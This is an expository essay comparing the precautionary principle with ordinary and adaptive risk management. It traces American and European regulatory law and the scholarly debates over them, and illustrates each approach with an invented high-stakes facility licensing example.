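# The precautionary principle and adaptive risk management in decisions about catastrophic risk

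## The two approaches and an example to test them on

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for deciding about activities that might do serious harm. The rules differ, but under all of them a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection. The main alternative is ordinary risk management, in which practitioners estimate the possible outcomes and their probabilities, then choose the option with the best balance of expected benefits and costs. Governments have used both to make decisions about chemicals, medicines and fisheries, and the same choice now arises for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

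The choice between the two approaches matters most when an activity might kill very many people and nobody knows how likely that is. Refusing the activity may give up large benefits without preventing any harm, while allowing it may lead to deaths that no later correction can undo. Supporters of precaution point to asbestos, where regulators waited for proof that the fibres caused lung disease and got it too late to prevent much of the harm. Critics think precaution does more harm than the risks it is meant to address. Stirling (2016), who studies the politics of technology, reports that they have called it "arbitrary", "capricious" and "irrational".

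### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Decision theorists distinguish risk, uncertainty and ignorance by how much the decision-maker knows, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets out the usual definitions. *Risk*, which in everyday speech covers any danger, here means that the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and can give each a probability. House fires and car crashes are risks in this sense because insurers have long records of them. *Uncertainty* means that the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes but has no reliable probabilities for them. *Ignorance* means that the decision-maker doesn't know some of the possible outcomes. The regulators who approved thalidomide for morning sickness around 1960 seem to have been ignorant in this sense. According to the economist Randall's *Risk and Precaution* (2011), the drug had been inadequately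 tested and caused serious birth defects in about 10,000 children.

*Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies* traces the distinction between risk and uncertainty to Frank Knight, who in 1921 used "risk" for what people can measure and "uncertainty" for what they cannot. Some users of Bayesian methods, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief, reject the distinction because they hold that one can always obtain a probability. If they are right, uncertainty is just risk with less reliable probabilities, and ordinary risk management applies everywhere. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson sees a mistake here, which he calls the "tuxedo fallacy". People treat a decision as if they were in a casino, where the gambler knows the odds, and this gives them an illusion of control.

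Both sides have a point. A person can always name a number, but the number may not deserve the weight a calculation then puts on it. A good part of the dispute between precaution and risk management is about whether it does.

### The Rio and Wingspread wordings

Most discussion of the precautionary principle starts from two texts of the 1990s. The earlier is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It says that if there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

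This requirement is modest because the damage must be serious or irreversible, the measures must be cost-effective, and states apply the approach "according to their capabilities". The text rules out only one reason for inaction, so a government that declines to act because action would cost too much has not violated it.

The second text came out of a three-day meeting in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American organisation, brought together 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists. According to SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), the participants believed that existing regulation, especially regulation based on risk assessment, had failed to protect people and the environment. They complained that it gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims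 with the difficult task of proving what had hurt them.

Their statement therefore goes further than Rio. When an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if some of the causes and effects are not fully established scientifically. The statement omits Rio's words "serious", "irreversible" and "cost-effective". The sentence that has caused most of the argument places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". The participants also wanted the process to be open and democratic, and to examine every alternative, including doing nothing.

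| | Rio, 1992 | Wingspread, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Threat of serious or irreversible damage | Threat of harm to health or the environment |
| Demand | Do not use scientific doubt as a reason to delay | Take precautionary measures |
| Cost | Measures must be cost-effective | Not mentioned |
| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On whoever proposes the activity |

Randall ranks such formulas by strength. At the weak end, uncertainty does not justify a failure to act, which is close to Rio. In the middle, plausible harm justifies intervention. At the strong end, where he puts Wingspread, uncertain harm requires intervention and the proponent bears the burden of proof. The difference between "justifies" and "requires" is important because a regulator who has a justification for intervening may still decide that the benefits are worth the danger.

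A burden of proof specifies who must show something and to what standard. Critics have often read the Wingspread sentence as requiring a company to prove its product absolutely safe, which nobody could do, so all innovation would stop. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a misconception. On its account, the proponent must show safety up to some threshold before going ahead, whereas previously an opponent had to show harm up to some threshold before a ban. The misreading is understandable, because SEHN's own announcement of the meeting said that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness" and mentioned no threshold.

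Medicine regulation is an example of a workable standard. The fact sheet in *The Precautionary Principle* (Raffensperger, Tickner and colleagues, 1998) points out that a manufacturer must demonstrate that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, and that new drugs still reach the market. This burden of proof also gives companies a reason to run tests, whereas they would have a reason not to look if they could sell a product until somebody proved harm.

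### Ordinary risk management and two of its forms

Ordinary risk management has two stages. Kreeger's *Assessing the Terms of Risk* quotes the US National Research Council's 1983 definitions of both. Risk assessment is "the characterization of the potential adverse effects of human exposures to environmental hazards". Risk management means "weighing policy alternatives and selecting the most appropriate regulatory action", based on the assessment as well as engineering, social and economic considerations. For example, a toxicologist assesses a solvent's risk by estimating how many cancers it will cause, and an official manages that risk by deciding whether to ban the solvent, limit it or leave it alone.

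The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) urged agencies to keep risk assessment and risk management conceptually distinct, so that a political choice could not be mistaken for a scientific finding. It advised against assigning them to separate organisations, since assessors need to know what regulators have to decide.

In the management stage the usual tool is cost-benefit analysis. The analyst lists the outcomes of each option and values each in money, working from what people would pay to get it or would accept as compensation for it. She then multiplies each value by its probability and adds up the results:

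*expected net benefit = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ*

Here *p* is the probability of an outcome and *v* is its value, which is negative for a loss. The decision-maker chooses the option with the highest total. Human lives are included in the same sum using the value of a statistical life, which is the total a group would pay for small cuts in risk that add up to one expected death avoided.

The weakness of this procedure is that it depends on probabilities that are hard to obtain. The Council's committee thought the basic problem was sparse and uncertain knowledge, and it saw no ready solution. At the time, scientists had tested only about 7,000 of more than five million known substances to see whether they cause cancer. Joel Tickner, one of the Wingspread participants, cited an estimate that an average risk assessment needs at least 50 assumptions, and concluded that different scientists assessing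 the same hazard can reach very different answers. This criticism is fair when an assessment gives only a number, but weaker when it also states its assumptions so that others can challenge them, as the committee wanted agencies to do in the assessments they published.

*Financial-style risk management* is the form most familiar from banks and insurers. It treats harm as a distribution of possible losses, each with a probability. A firm can measure that distribution, then price the risk, cap it, hold capital against it or pass it to someone else. Randall explains why this can work. A person can sensibly accept every bet with a positive expected value if each stake is small relative to her wealth and she will bet many times. An insurer is in an even better position. If 100,000 households each face a one-in-1,000 chance of a fire in a year, and the fires are unconnected, the insurer can expect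 about 100 fires, and the actual number will rarely be far from that. Some economists extend the argument to the state. They reason that a government is rich enough to act as its own insurer, so it should reduce a hazard only until further reduction costs more than the expected loss it removes.

The argument holds only if losses are largely independent of one another, the odds are known and steady, and no single loss is large enough to force the player to stop playing. Rising seas violate the first condition because they would hit every coastal town together. An accident that kills a large share of a population comes close to violating all three.

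*Adaptive risk management* relies less on the first estimate. The decision-maker proceeds in reversible stages, monitors the results, and settles in advance which findings will change the policy. Raffensperger and colleagues' collection includes a small, clear example, a rule the US Department of Agriculture proposed for organic farming. Private certifiers had generally kept highly soluble mined nitrogen out of organic farming. The proposal would have let farmers use it, but required them to stop or modify the practice if nitrate levels in a neighbouring well rose over two or more crop years.

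Frederick Kirschenmann, a farmer who had been at Wingspread, objected that this rule would stop the practice only after the damage had occurred. For a well, that may be acceptable if the water recovers. His objection is stronger when the harm is larger or more permanent, and it is nearly decisive when monitoring can't detect anything before the catastrophe itself.

Despite these differences, precaution and risk management can work together. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*, an article on monitoring the safety of medicines, finds the ordinary procedure adequate when analysts can characterise and quantify a risk. It turns to precaution when they can't, as with gene therapies that have very little safety data, or rare effects that appear only after years of treatment. Randall also wants both approaches in a single framework. The Wingspread fact sheet recommends, in some cases, slowing down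 to learn more, which an adaptive manager would readily accept.

### How deaths enter the decision

The approaches differ most in how they treat a possible death toll. In precaution it works as a **limit**. *The Idea of Precaution*, on the ethics of biotechnology, describes a duty to prevent possible damage or hold it to a "permissible degree", even when its probability is known only to be above zero. In a strict version formulated by the philosopher Martin Peterson, the decision-maker rules out any option with some chance of an outcome below a fixed threshold, however large its benefits, and then compares the rest. Weaker versions are less absolute, and Rio's wording lets cost affect the choice of measures, but the central idea of precaution is that some harms should be ruled out rather than weighed against benefits.

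In financial-style management, deaths are an **amount of loss** that can be added up and outweighed by enough benefit. In a plain expected-value sum, a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people counts the same as one certain death. A manager can add a penalty for very large losses, or a cap on them, but she still weighs the number of deaths against other quantities.

An adaptive manager treats deaths as a signal to change policy, but would rather act on an earlier warning, such as nitrate in a well. Either signal is useful only if it shows that the policy is wrong while there is still time to change it.

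### The example

Suppose a company asks for a licence to run a new kind of facility. The licence is worth $20 billion a year, but a single accident at the facility would kill one million people. Experts disagree about which of two theories correctly describes how the accident could happen. They give 95% credence (their degree of belief) to a reassuring theory, on which the yearly chance of the accident is one in a million, and 5% to an alarming theory, on which it is one in 100. These numbers are invented, and later sections apply each method to them.

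| Theory | Credence | Yearly chance of accident | Expected deaths a year if the theory is true | Share of the overall expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 95% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Alarming | 5% | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 500 |

Adding the last column gives about 500 expected deaths a year, and an overall yearly chance of an accident of roughly one in 2,000.

The figure of 500 deaths a year is an average of the two theories' predictions, weighted by the experts' credence in each. One theory implies a long-run average of one death a year and the other implies 10,000. Nearly all of the 500 comes from the second theory, which the experts think is probably false. In any given year, either no one or a million people will die from this cause. The expected number of deaths is also nearly proportional to the experts' 5% credence in the alarming theory. If they lowered that credence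 to 1%, the expectation would fall to about 100 deaths a year, and if they raised it to 10%, it would rise to about 1,000.

Whether the licence is a case of risk or of uncertainty therefore depends on whether one trusts the 5% figure. Someone who trusts it has a complete set of probabilities and can calculate, but someone who thinks it merely stands in for "we do not know" has two theories and no reliable way to weigh them. The example excludes ignorance by assuming that the accident is the only thing that can go wrong, which real decision-makers can seldom assume.

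## What the law has required since 1970, and whether it shifted

Regulators seldom choose freely between precaution and risk management, because a legislature or court has usually already decided what they must show before acting, whether they may consider cost, and who gets the benefit of the doubt. Much of American law moved from demanding safety in the 1970s to demanding calculation from about 1980. This shift is often presented as the general history, but it fits Europe poorly, because the precautionary principle gained most of its legal standing there after 1990.

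### The United States in the 1970s

The Clean Air Act of 1970 is probably the clearest American example of precaution in a statute. Section 109, as it appears in the U.S. Code's *National primary and secondary ambient air quality standards* (2011), directs the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set standards that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards*, the EPA must set these standards without considering costs, and the Supreme Court unanimously confirmed this in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). States can consider costs later, when they plan how to meet the standards.

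A margin of safety makes sense for a pollutant that is harmless below some level, because the regulator can find that level and set the limit lower. If no level is known to be harmless, only a limit of zero would be fully safe, and a regulator who sets a higher one must decide how much harm to allow. The Clean Air Act gives no formula for that decision. Since 1977, however, it has required a review process much like the one an adaptive manager would want. EPA must review its standards every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee that also reports gaps in knowledge.

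In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), a case about leaded petrol, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit considered how much evidence a regulator needs. Refiners had added lead since 1923, and about 90% of American petrol contained it. Nobody disputed that lead is poisonous in high concentrations or that people absorb some from the air. But people also took in lead from food, and some children swallowed it in flakes of old paint. Lead in the blood has the same effect whatever its source, so nobody could isolate the harm from petrol. EPA stopped looking for the exact amount of airborne lead that endangers health. It asked instead whether petrol added significantly to people's total exposure, concluded in 1973 that it did, and ordered refiners to cut lead in steps to an average of half a gram per gallon.

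The statute let EPA control an additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The lead manufacturers argued that EPA therefore had to prove actual harm, and harm from petrol alone. A panel of judges set the rules aside in December 1974 because, according to a *Washington Post* article reprinted in the Congressional Record, EPA had not supplied "definite proof". The full court then reversed the panel by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright pointed out that a hurricane can endanger a town that then escapes unscathed, so EPA was right to read "will endanger" as "presents a significant risk of harm". He added that a small chance of great harm can endanger the public just as a great chance of small harm can. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) noted how close the vote was and how deeply the judges differed. Congress sided with Wright in 1977, when it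 amended the Act to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

*Ethyl* reduced the proof a regulator needed but left the burden of proof on her. EPA still had to consider all the relevant science and show the court a rational basis for its decision. Under the Wingspread formula, by contrast, the lead companies would have had to show their product was safe. If a statute with the same wording covered the invented facility from the previous section, the regulator would not have to refuse the licence, but she probably could, since a yearly chance of one in 2,000 that a million people die is a small chance of a very great harm.

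The Supreme Court enforced something closer to an absolute limit in *TVA v. Hill* (1978). The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development corporation, had nearly finished the Tellico Dam when a biologist found a small fish called the snail darter in the stretch of river the dam would flood. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 required federal agencies to make sure their projects did not jeopardise an endangered species. The Court stopped the dam by six votes to three, although Congress had spent more than $100 million on it. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had intended to reverse the trend towards extinction "whatever the cost".

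The absolute limit lasted only a few months, because Congress amended the Act later in 1978 to let a committee of senior officials grant exemptions. The committee considered Tellico in January 1979 and unanimously refused an exemption, largely because the dam's benefits would not cover even the cost of finishing it. Congress then exempted the dam in a rider to a spending bill, overriding a decision that both precaution and cost-benefit analysis supported.

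### The turn to calculation, 1980 to 1985

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, lowered its limit for benzene, a solvent that causes leukaemia, in air from ten parts per million to one. OSHA's policy was to set the lowest feasible limit for carcinogens with no known safe level, so it did not estimate how many cancers the change would prevent. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case.

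Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the five justices in the majority, said that OSHA must first show that existing exposure more likely than not poses a "significant risk". He said a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but a one-in-1,000 chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be.

Under Stevens's opinion, OSHA did not need scientific certainty and could choose assumptions that erred on the side of too much protection. In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the Court rejected the argument that OSHA must weigh costs against benefits, though the agency still had to measure a danger at least roughly. In 1987 OSHA reissued the one-part limit for benzene, this time with an estimate of the leukaemia deaths.

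The Benzene test is hard to apply to catastrophic risks. Suppose that the million people at risk from the invented facility are its workers and neighbours, and that an accident would kill them all. Averaged over the two theories, each person's chance of dying in an accident over a 45-year working life is about 18 in 1,000, far above Stevens's example. But the experts give the alarming theory only a 5% chance of being true, and if the reassuring theory is true, each person's chance of dying is about 1 in 22,000. A regulator could therefore show a significant risk by averaging the theories, but not if it had to show that the alarming theory is more likely than not to be true. Stevens had no reason to choose between these readings of the test, but the choice may decide a case about an accident that has never happened.

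Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12291, issued in February 1981, went further than the Court. It prohibited agencies from issuing a regulation unless the potential benefits to society outweighed the potential costs. For each major rule, usually one with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, the agency had to write a "regulatory impact analysis" and send it to the White House budget office. The order applied only as far as the law permitted, so EPA had to estimate the costs of air quality standards even where the Clean Air Act forbade it to consider those costs in setting them.

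Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, trace American impact assessment to orders by Jimmy Carter as well as Reagan, and note that Bill Clinton reaffirmed it. Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993 says that benefits must "justify" costs, which leaves more room for benefits that cannot be expressed in money.

The National Research Council's 1983 report, which distinguished assessing a risk from managing it, was advisory. Its practical influence came from the steps it set out for assessment. The assessor determines whether a substance can cause a given harm, how the harm grows with the dose, and how much of the substance people encounter, then combines the answers into an estimate with its uncertainties. EPA based its 1986 guidelines on cancer risk on these steps, and an agency that had to satisfy the Benzene test needed a similar method.

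Cost-benefit analysis could also produce stricter rules. In 1985, under Reagan's order, EPA cut the lead allowed in leaded petrol by about another 90%, and justified the cut with an analysis in which the benefits were several times the costs. EPA had made the earlier cuts, at issue in *Ethyl*, on precautionary grounds. Those cuts helped provide the evidence for the 1985 analysis, because researchers saw lead in Americans' blood fall as lead in petrol fell.

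### American law since then

The older statutes stayed in force alongside this new analysis. Stone (2001), in *Is There a Precautionary Principle?*, found the principle too vague to apply, but thought that American regulators already practised much of what its supporters wanted. He observed that they commonly force companies to reduce an activity below the level that the expected damage would justify. For food ingredients and workplace chemicals, they often derive a limit from animal tests without further considering costs and benefits.

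Congress has moved towards precaution in regulating chemicals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company could start making a new chemical if EPA did not object within a set period. A 2016 amendment requires EPA to reach a finding on the chemical's safety before manufacture begins. EPA must also judge whether a chemical poses an "unreasonable risk" without regard to cost, although it considers cost when choosing how to restrict the chemical.

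The second Trump administration has moved in the opposite direction. A January 2025 executive order requires agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one. It also caps the total cost of new rules without counting their benefits, so the order is hard to call cost-benefit analysis. In February 2026 EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which had relied on the wording Congress used to endorse *Ethyl*. The agency argued mainly that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority over global climate change, so the withdrawal does not settle how much proof of danger a regulator needs.

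### Europe: from *Vorsorge* to simplification

The European principle began in West Germany as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, for which Read and O'Riordan suggest "fore-care" as a literal translation (*The precautionary principle under fire*). Bobbert (2025) finds an early version in the federal government's environmental programme of 1971, which said that policy should prevent future damage through precaution and planning instead of reacting to damage already done (*Environmental damage, climate change and the precautionary principle from an ethical perspective*). The Federal Immission Control Act of 1974 made this a duty for industry. It required operators of large plants to limit emissions as far as the state of technology allowed, even if nobody could show that their plant was harming anyone. Authorities therefore needed to know what the technology could achieve, which is much easier to find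 out than how many illnesses a plant's emissions cause.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court also considered how much precaution the law requires against a possible catastrophe, in a 1978 ruling on a fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took the precautions required by the latest science and technology. The court held that if those precautions were not yet technically possible, the authorities must refuse the licence. But it did not require absolute safety, since that would rule out almost any use of technology. The authorities had to exclude damage for practical purposes, and citizens had to accept the uncertainty that remained beyond the limits of "practical reason".

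In a 1985 case about a planned reactor at Wyhl, the Federal Administrative Court added that officials must consider every scientifically defensible view, not only the prevailing one. Under this standard, a regulator could probably accept the invented facility if the one-in-a-million theory were the only serious one, but she could not dismiss the alarming theory merely because 95% of expert credence was against it. German law thus gives a minority theory more weight than the strict reading of the Benzene test does.

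The Maastricht Treaty, which founded the European Union (EU) and took effect in 1993, made precaution part of European law. It states that environmental policy "shall be based on the precautionary principle", but does not define the principle or specify what it requires in a particular case. The European Commission tried to clarify the principle in a Communication of February 2000. According to Bobbert's summary of the Communication, officials could use the principle to ban or recall a product when the data did not allow a full risk assessment.

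The Commission attached conditions. A precautionary measure should:

- be proportionate to the level of protection that the authorities have chosen;
- treat similar cases alike and fit with measures already taken;
- follow an examination of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting;
- remain open to review as the science develops;
- make clear who has to produce the missing evidence.

The Commission also treated precaution as part of risk management. Scientists first assess the danger as completely as they can, and politicians then decide whether the remaining doubt calls for action. The Commission did not require all producers to prove their products safe. It noted that makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives already had to obtain approval before selling them, and left the burden of proof for other products to be decided case by case.

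The Communication is guidance, but judges have enforced similar conditions. The EU banned the antibiotic virginiamycin from animal feed in 1998 because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people. In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban despite incomplete evidence, but said that regulators cannot act on a "purely hypothetical" risk.

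France gave the principle constitutional rank in its Environmental Charter of 2005. Under Article 5, if damage is scientifically uncertain but could affect the environment in a "serious and irreversible" way, public authorities must have the risks assessed and adopt provisional, proportionate measures. This trigger is narrower than the Rio Declaration's, which covers damage that is serious or irreversible. The response is partly adaptive, since the authorities expect to revisit provisional measures.

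Read and O'Riordan, who support the principle, argue that governments have steadily downgraded it since Rio. They cite voluntary self-regulation by companies and a rival "innovation principle", which industry groups have promoted in Brussels. Their claim is wrong about legal texts up to 2005, because the Commission's Communication and the French Charter both came after Rio. It has proved more accurate as a warning about how governments would use the principle.

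Since 2025 the EU has passed or proposed a series of "omnibus" laws to simplify its rules. One concerns a 2024 directive that requires large companies to look for harm to people and the environment along their supply chains. Bobbert describes the directive as a broad extension of precaution, from single products to a company's whole conduct. EU lawmakers first delayed the directive and then, in early 2026, limited it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million.

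A December 2025 proposal on pesticides may matter more for precaution. It would give many active substances approval with no expiry date, instead of approval for a fixed period. Manufacturers now have to show again at each renewal that their product is safe. Without renewals, regulators would first need a reason to reopen the case, and much of the burden of proof would shift back to them. The Commission presents these laws as cuts in paperwork, and they do not change the treaty's precautionary clause.

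International judges have meanwhile given the principle more weight. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, issued a unanimous advisory opinion on states' duties over climate change. It treated precaution as a guide to how much care states must take under their existing duty to prevent significant environmental harm, so a government can't use scientific doubt to excuse delay. Lawyers can now cite the opinion when they argue that a state did too little, though it is not binding and did not make precaution a separate obligation.

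### Whether America and Europe changed places

These histories seem to support the political scientist David Vogel, who thinks that the United States and Europe swapped roles. Summarising his book *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) in The Regulatory Review, he writes that American health, safety and environmental standards were likely to be stricter than European ones from 1960 to 1990, and that European standards have been likely to be stricter since. His examples from the first period include pesticides, car emissions and the approval of new drugs, and those from the second include beef hormones, genetically modified crops, chemicals and climate change.

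Vogel gives three causes. After 1990 the European public became more alarmed about risks than the American public. American politicians divided along party lines over regulation, while European leaders on the left and right kept supporting it. The criteria for making rules also diverged. American procedures increasingly guarded against regulating something harmless (a false positive). After several scandals in which officials acted too late, Europeans worried more about failing to regulate something dangerous (a false negative).

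*Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) tested the idea on a random sample of risks. Earlier scholars had mostly studied prominent cases, which may not be typical. The team collected 11,992 descriptions of risks from 252 sources, dropped those from other regions, merged duplicates and drew 100 at random from the remaining 2,878. For each risk in each year from 1970 to 2004, two coders judged which side had the stricter legal rule. They gave +1 if it was Europe, −1 if it was the United States, and 0 if the rules were equally strict or they could not tell. They also weighted the scores by how confident they were.

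Over the whole period the average was almost exactly zero: +0.04 with the weights and −0.02 without them. Between the first five years and the last five it moved towards Europe by 0.06 with the weights and 0.12 without, mostly after about 1990. A complete reversal in three to six of the 100 risks would be enough to produce a change of that size. The patterns for individual risks varied a good deal:

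| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout (including 12 with no information) | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Moved towards greater European strictness | 21 |
| Moved towards greater American strictness | 14 |
| Went back and forth, or another pattern | 12 |

Only five risks went from being regulated more strictly in America to more strictly in Europe, the full switch that Vogel describes. Even the small average trend is uncertain. The two coders' weighted scores differed by 0.10 on average, which is more than the trend itself, although both coders found a shift towards greater European strictness after 1990. The American team also found older European rules harder to locate, which may have made the United States look stricter in the 1970s than it was.

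Vogel replied that he had studied only important risks caused by business. Wiener and colleagues then tentatively picked out 80 business-caused risks in their sample, and the five full switches were still only 6% of those. They also objected that the United States had been more precautionary since 1990 about tobacco and fine particles in the air, which kill more people than most of Vogel's examples. The two sides mostly agreed on the cases that both books examined. Europe did become stricter on hormones, modified crops, chemicals and climate. The two sides disagreed about mad cow disease, where Wiener and colleagues judged American policy more cautious, especially on blood donations.

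Vogel seems to be right about a set of prominent disputes but wrong to generalise from them. His third cause also fits the timing poorly, as Wiener and colleagues point out. American presidents had introduced impact assessment by 1981, about a decade before the shift it is supposed to explain, and the EU began to adopt it in 2001. If impact assessment restrains precaution, it should have done so in America before 1990 and in Europe more recently.

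The sample's average can't show which side is more careful about catastrophic risks, however. Most of the 100 hazards were ordinary, and several came from sport and recreation. Hammitt and colleagues weighted every risk equally, whatever its death toll. Their category of "global" risks contributed only one case, on which Europe was stricter in all 35 years.

The comparison also cannot test whether regulation moved generally from precaution to risk management. The scores are relative, so the average would not have changed if both sides had become much stricter or much laxer together. The coders also recorded how strict each rule was, but not how regulators arrived at it. The 1985 lead limit, for example, was strict but came out of a cost-benefit analysis.

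### Insurance, precaution and the spread of risk management

François Ewald, a French historian of insurance, reverses this sequence. In "The Return of Descartes's Malicious Demon" (2002), he describes three ways modern societies have dealt with harm. For most of the nineteenth century, the law held individuals responsible for looking after themselves, and an injured worker had to prove that somebody was at fault to get compensation. A French law of 1898 made employers pay for industrial accidents regardless of fault, and they insured themselves against the cost. Society now accepted that factories would injure a fairly predictable number of people each year, and shared the expense.

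According to Ewald, insurance works as long as statisticians can count the accidents and money can make up for them. Late in the twentieth century, people began to worry about harms that meet neither condition, such as contaminated blood supplies and climate damage. Decision-makers then have to consider what they can only suspect, much as Descartes made himself suppose that a demon might be deceiving him. Ewald sees precaution as the response to this situation, so he places it after insurance in his history.

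Other scholars have described the spread of risk management in the same years. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argues in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) that from the mid-1990s hospitals, universities and government departments copied the methods of large companies, with risk registers, internal controls and senior staff responsible for risk. He thinks much of this protects the organisation from blame more than the public from harm. Melinda Cooper, a social theorist, examines how financial methods are applied to the natural world in "Turbulent Worlds" (2010). She discusses weather derivatives, contracts that pay out according to temperature or rainfall, as one way investors make money from an unpredictable environment.

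These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Ewald writes about what society holds decision-makers responsible for, Power about how organisations run themselves, and Cooper about what traders buy and sell. A chemical company can keep a risk register and hedge against a hot summer, and still have to register its products before selling them in Europe. Part of the disagreement comes from the starting date, since Ewald's age of insurance begins in 1898, whereas a history that starts in 1970 begins just as precaution appears. None of the three authors measured how common each approach was, so their work helps explain why institutions changed but can't establish how much.

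The response to terrorism after September 2001 suggests that precaution and insurance can grow together, rather than one simply replacing the other. Aradau and van Munster (2007), in *Governing Terrorism through Risk*, describe a precautionary policy in which governments tried to avoid catastrophe by any means, including more surveillance and the indefinite detention of suspects. Meanwhile, American insurers declared that terrorism was no longer an insurable risk. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the federal government shares the largest losses so that private companies can keep selling cover. The Act was meant to be temporary, but Congress has renewed it several times. Aradau and van Munster use the case to argue against the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who held that the new catastrophic risks had made private insurance obsolete.

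### What the record supports in each jurisdiction

In the United States, the work regulators must do before they act changed around 1980. Since then they have usually had to estimate the danger and, for a major rule, the rule's costs and benefits. Congress left the precautionary statutes in place, and in 2016 it made the law on chemicals more precautionary. American regulators therefore work under both precaution and calculation, and the statute they are applying determines which one governs. The measures of 2025 and 2026 are more a turn against regulation than a move to better calculation.

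The EU moved towards precaution between 1992 and the mid-2000s, but it adopted proportionality, cost assessment and review at nearly the same time. Recent simplification laws narrow some precautionary duties but leave the principle in the treaty. It is too early to say how much protection will be lost. Germany has the longest continuous record of precaution. Its courts have required strict precaution for nuclear power since the 1970s, while accepting that some risk will remain. France's constitution includes the principle and requires authorities to assess the risk and take provisional measures, but it does not oblige them to impose a ban.

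## Deciding whether a threat calls for precaution

When a law names the precautionary principle, officials must still decide which threats are serious enough to call for precaution, how much evidence is enough, and what to do in response. Philosophers and economists have proposed rules specific enough to settle these questions. Under nearly all of them, the regulator would refuse or restrict the hypothetical facility. The rules lead to different decisions when refusing it is also dangerous, and critics have used such cases to argue that no rule of this kind can work.

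### A rule with three blanks

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher of science Daniel Steel treats the principle as a template with three parts to fill in: a harm condition, which describes the damage that matters; a knowledge condition, which describes how much evidence must link an activity to that damage; and a recommended precaution. Two of his examples concern the same harm but require different amounts of evidence. In the one that requires less, a regulator bans an activity if it might lead to irreversible harm. In the other, if some scientific evidence shows that the activity will lead to such harm, the regulator replaces it with an alternative where feasible.

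Steel also uses the Rio wording to argue that regulators should avoid any decision rule that gives no answer until the science is settled. A regulator who accepts this limit can't rely only on a cost-benefit analysis that needs numerical probabilities when nobody has any, so the limit matters even though it can sound obvious. "The Paralyzing Principle" (2002), an article in the magazine *Regulation* by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes weak versions of the principle as ones "to which no reasonable person could object". But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that opponents of regulation have often used a lack of proof as an argument for waiting, so not everyone already follows the weak version.

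The chosen precaution must then pass two tests. It is *consistent* if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also count against it. It is *efficient* if no cheaper precaution passes the consistency test. Steel mentions the 2003 American invasion of Iraq. The principle can't justify a preventive war if every version that recommends the war also counts against it.

To fill in the blanks, Steel starts from a safety target and defines harm as failing to meet it. He then picks the least demanding knowledge condition that still gives consistent advice. For the facility, the target might be that no accident kills a million people, and the knowledge condition might be a scientifically plausible mechanism. The alarming theory supplies one, so the regulator should act. She could refuse the licence, but that would give up $20 billion a year. If a containment building costing $3 billion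 a year would prevent the accident on either theory, efficiency favours granting the licence on condition that the company builds it.

Randall's general form has similar parts. If there is evidence stronger than some level E that an activity poses a threat worse than T, the regulator should use a remedy more potent than R. A threat combines the size of a harm with its likelihood, while E measures how well people understand the matter. Remedies range from preventing the harm to adapting after it has happened, and Randall wants them to provide both protection and evidence. He sets a lower threshold for using remedies that will produce more evidence. A two-year delay is therefore easier to justify if scientists spend it testing the two theories.

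Whether the principle calls for precaution depends heavily on how its blanks are filled, and the usual entries are vague. In his review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Neil Manson discusses how Steel applies the consistency test to climate change. Steel calls the effects of warming catastrophic because they could severely harm many millions of people. He thinks an effective carbon tax would not be catastrophic, since economists estimate that it would cost 1% to 3.5% of world output by 2050. The rule can therefore recommend the tax without also counting against it. Manson agrees that most people would classify these cases as Steel does, but he asks how a regulator should compare a health catastrophe with an economic one when the answer is less obvious.

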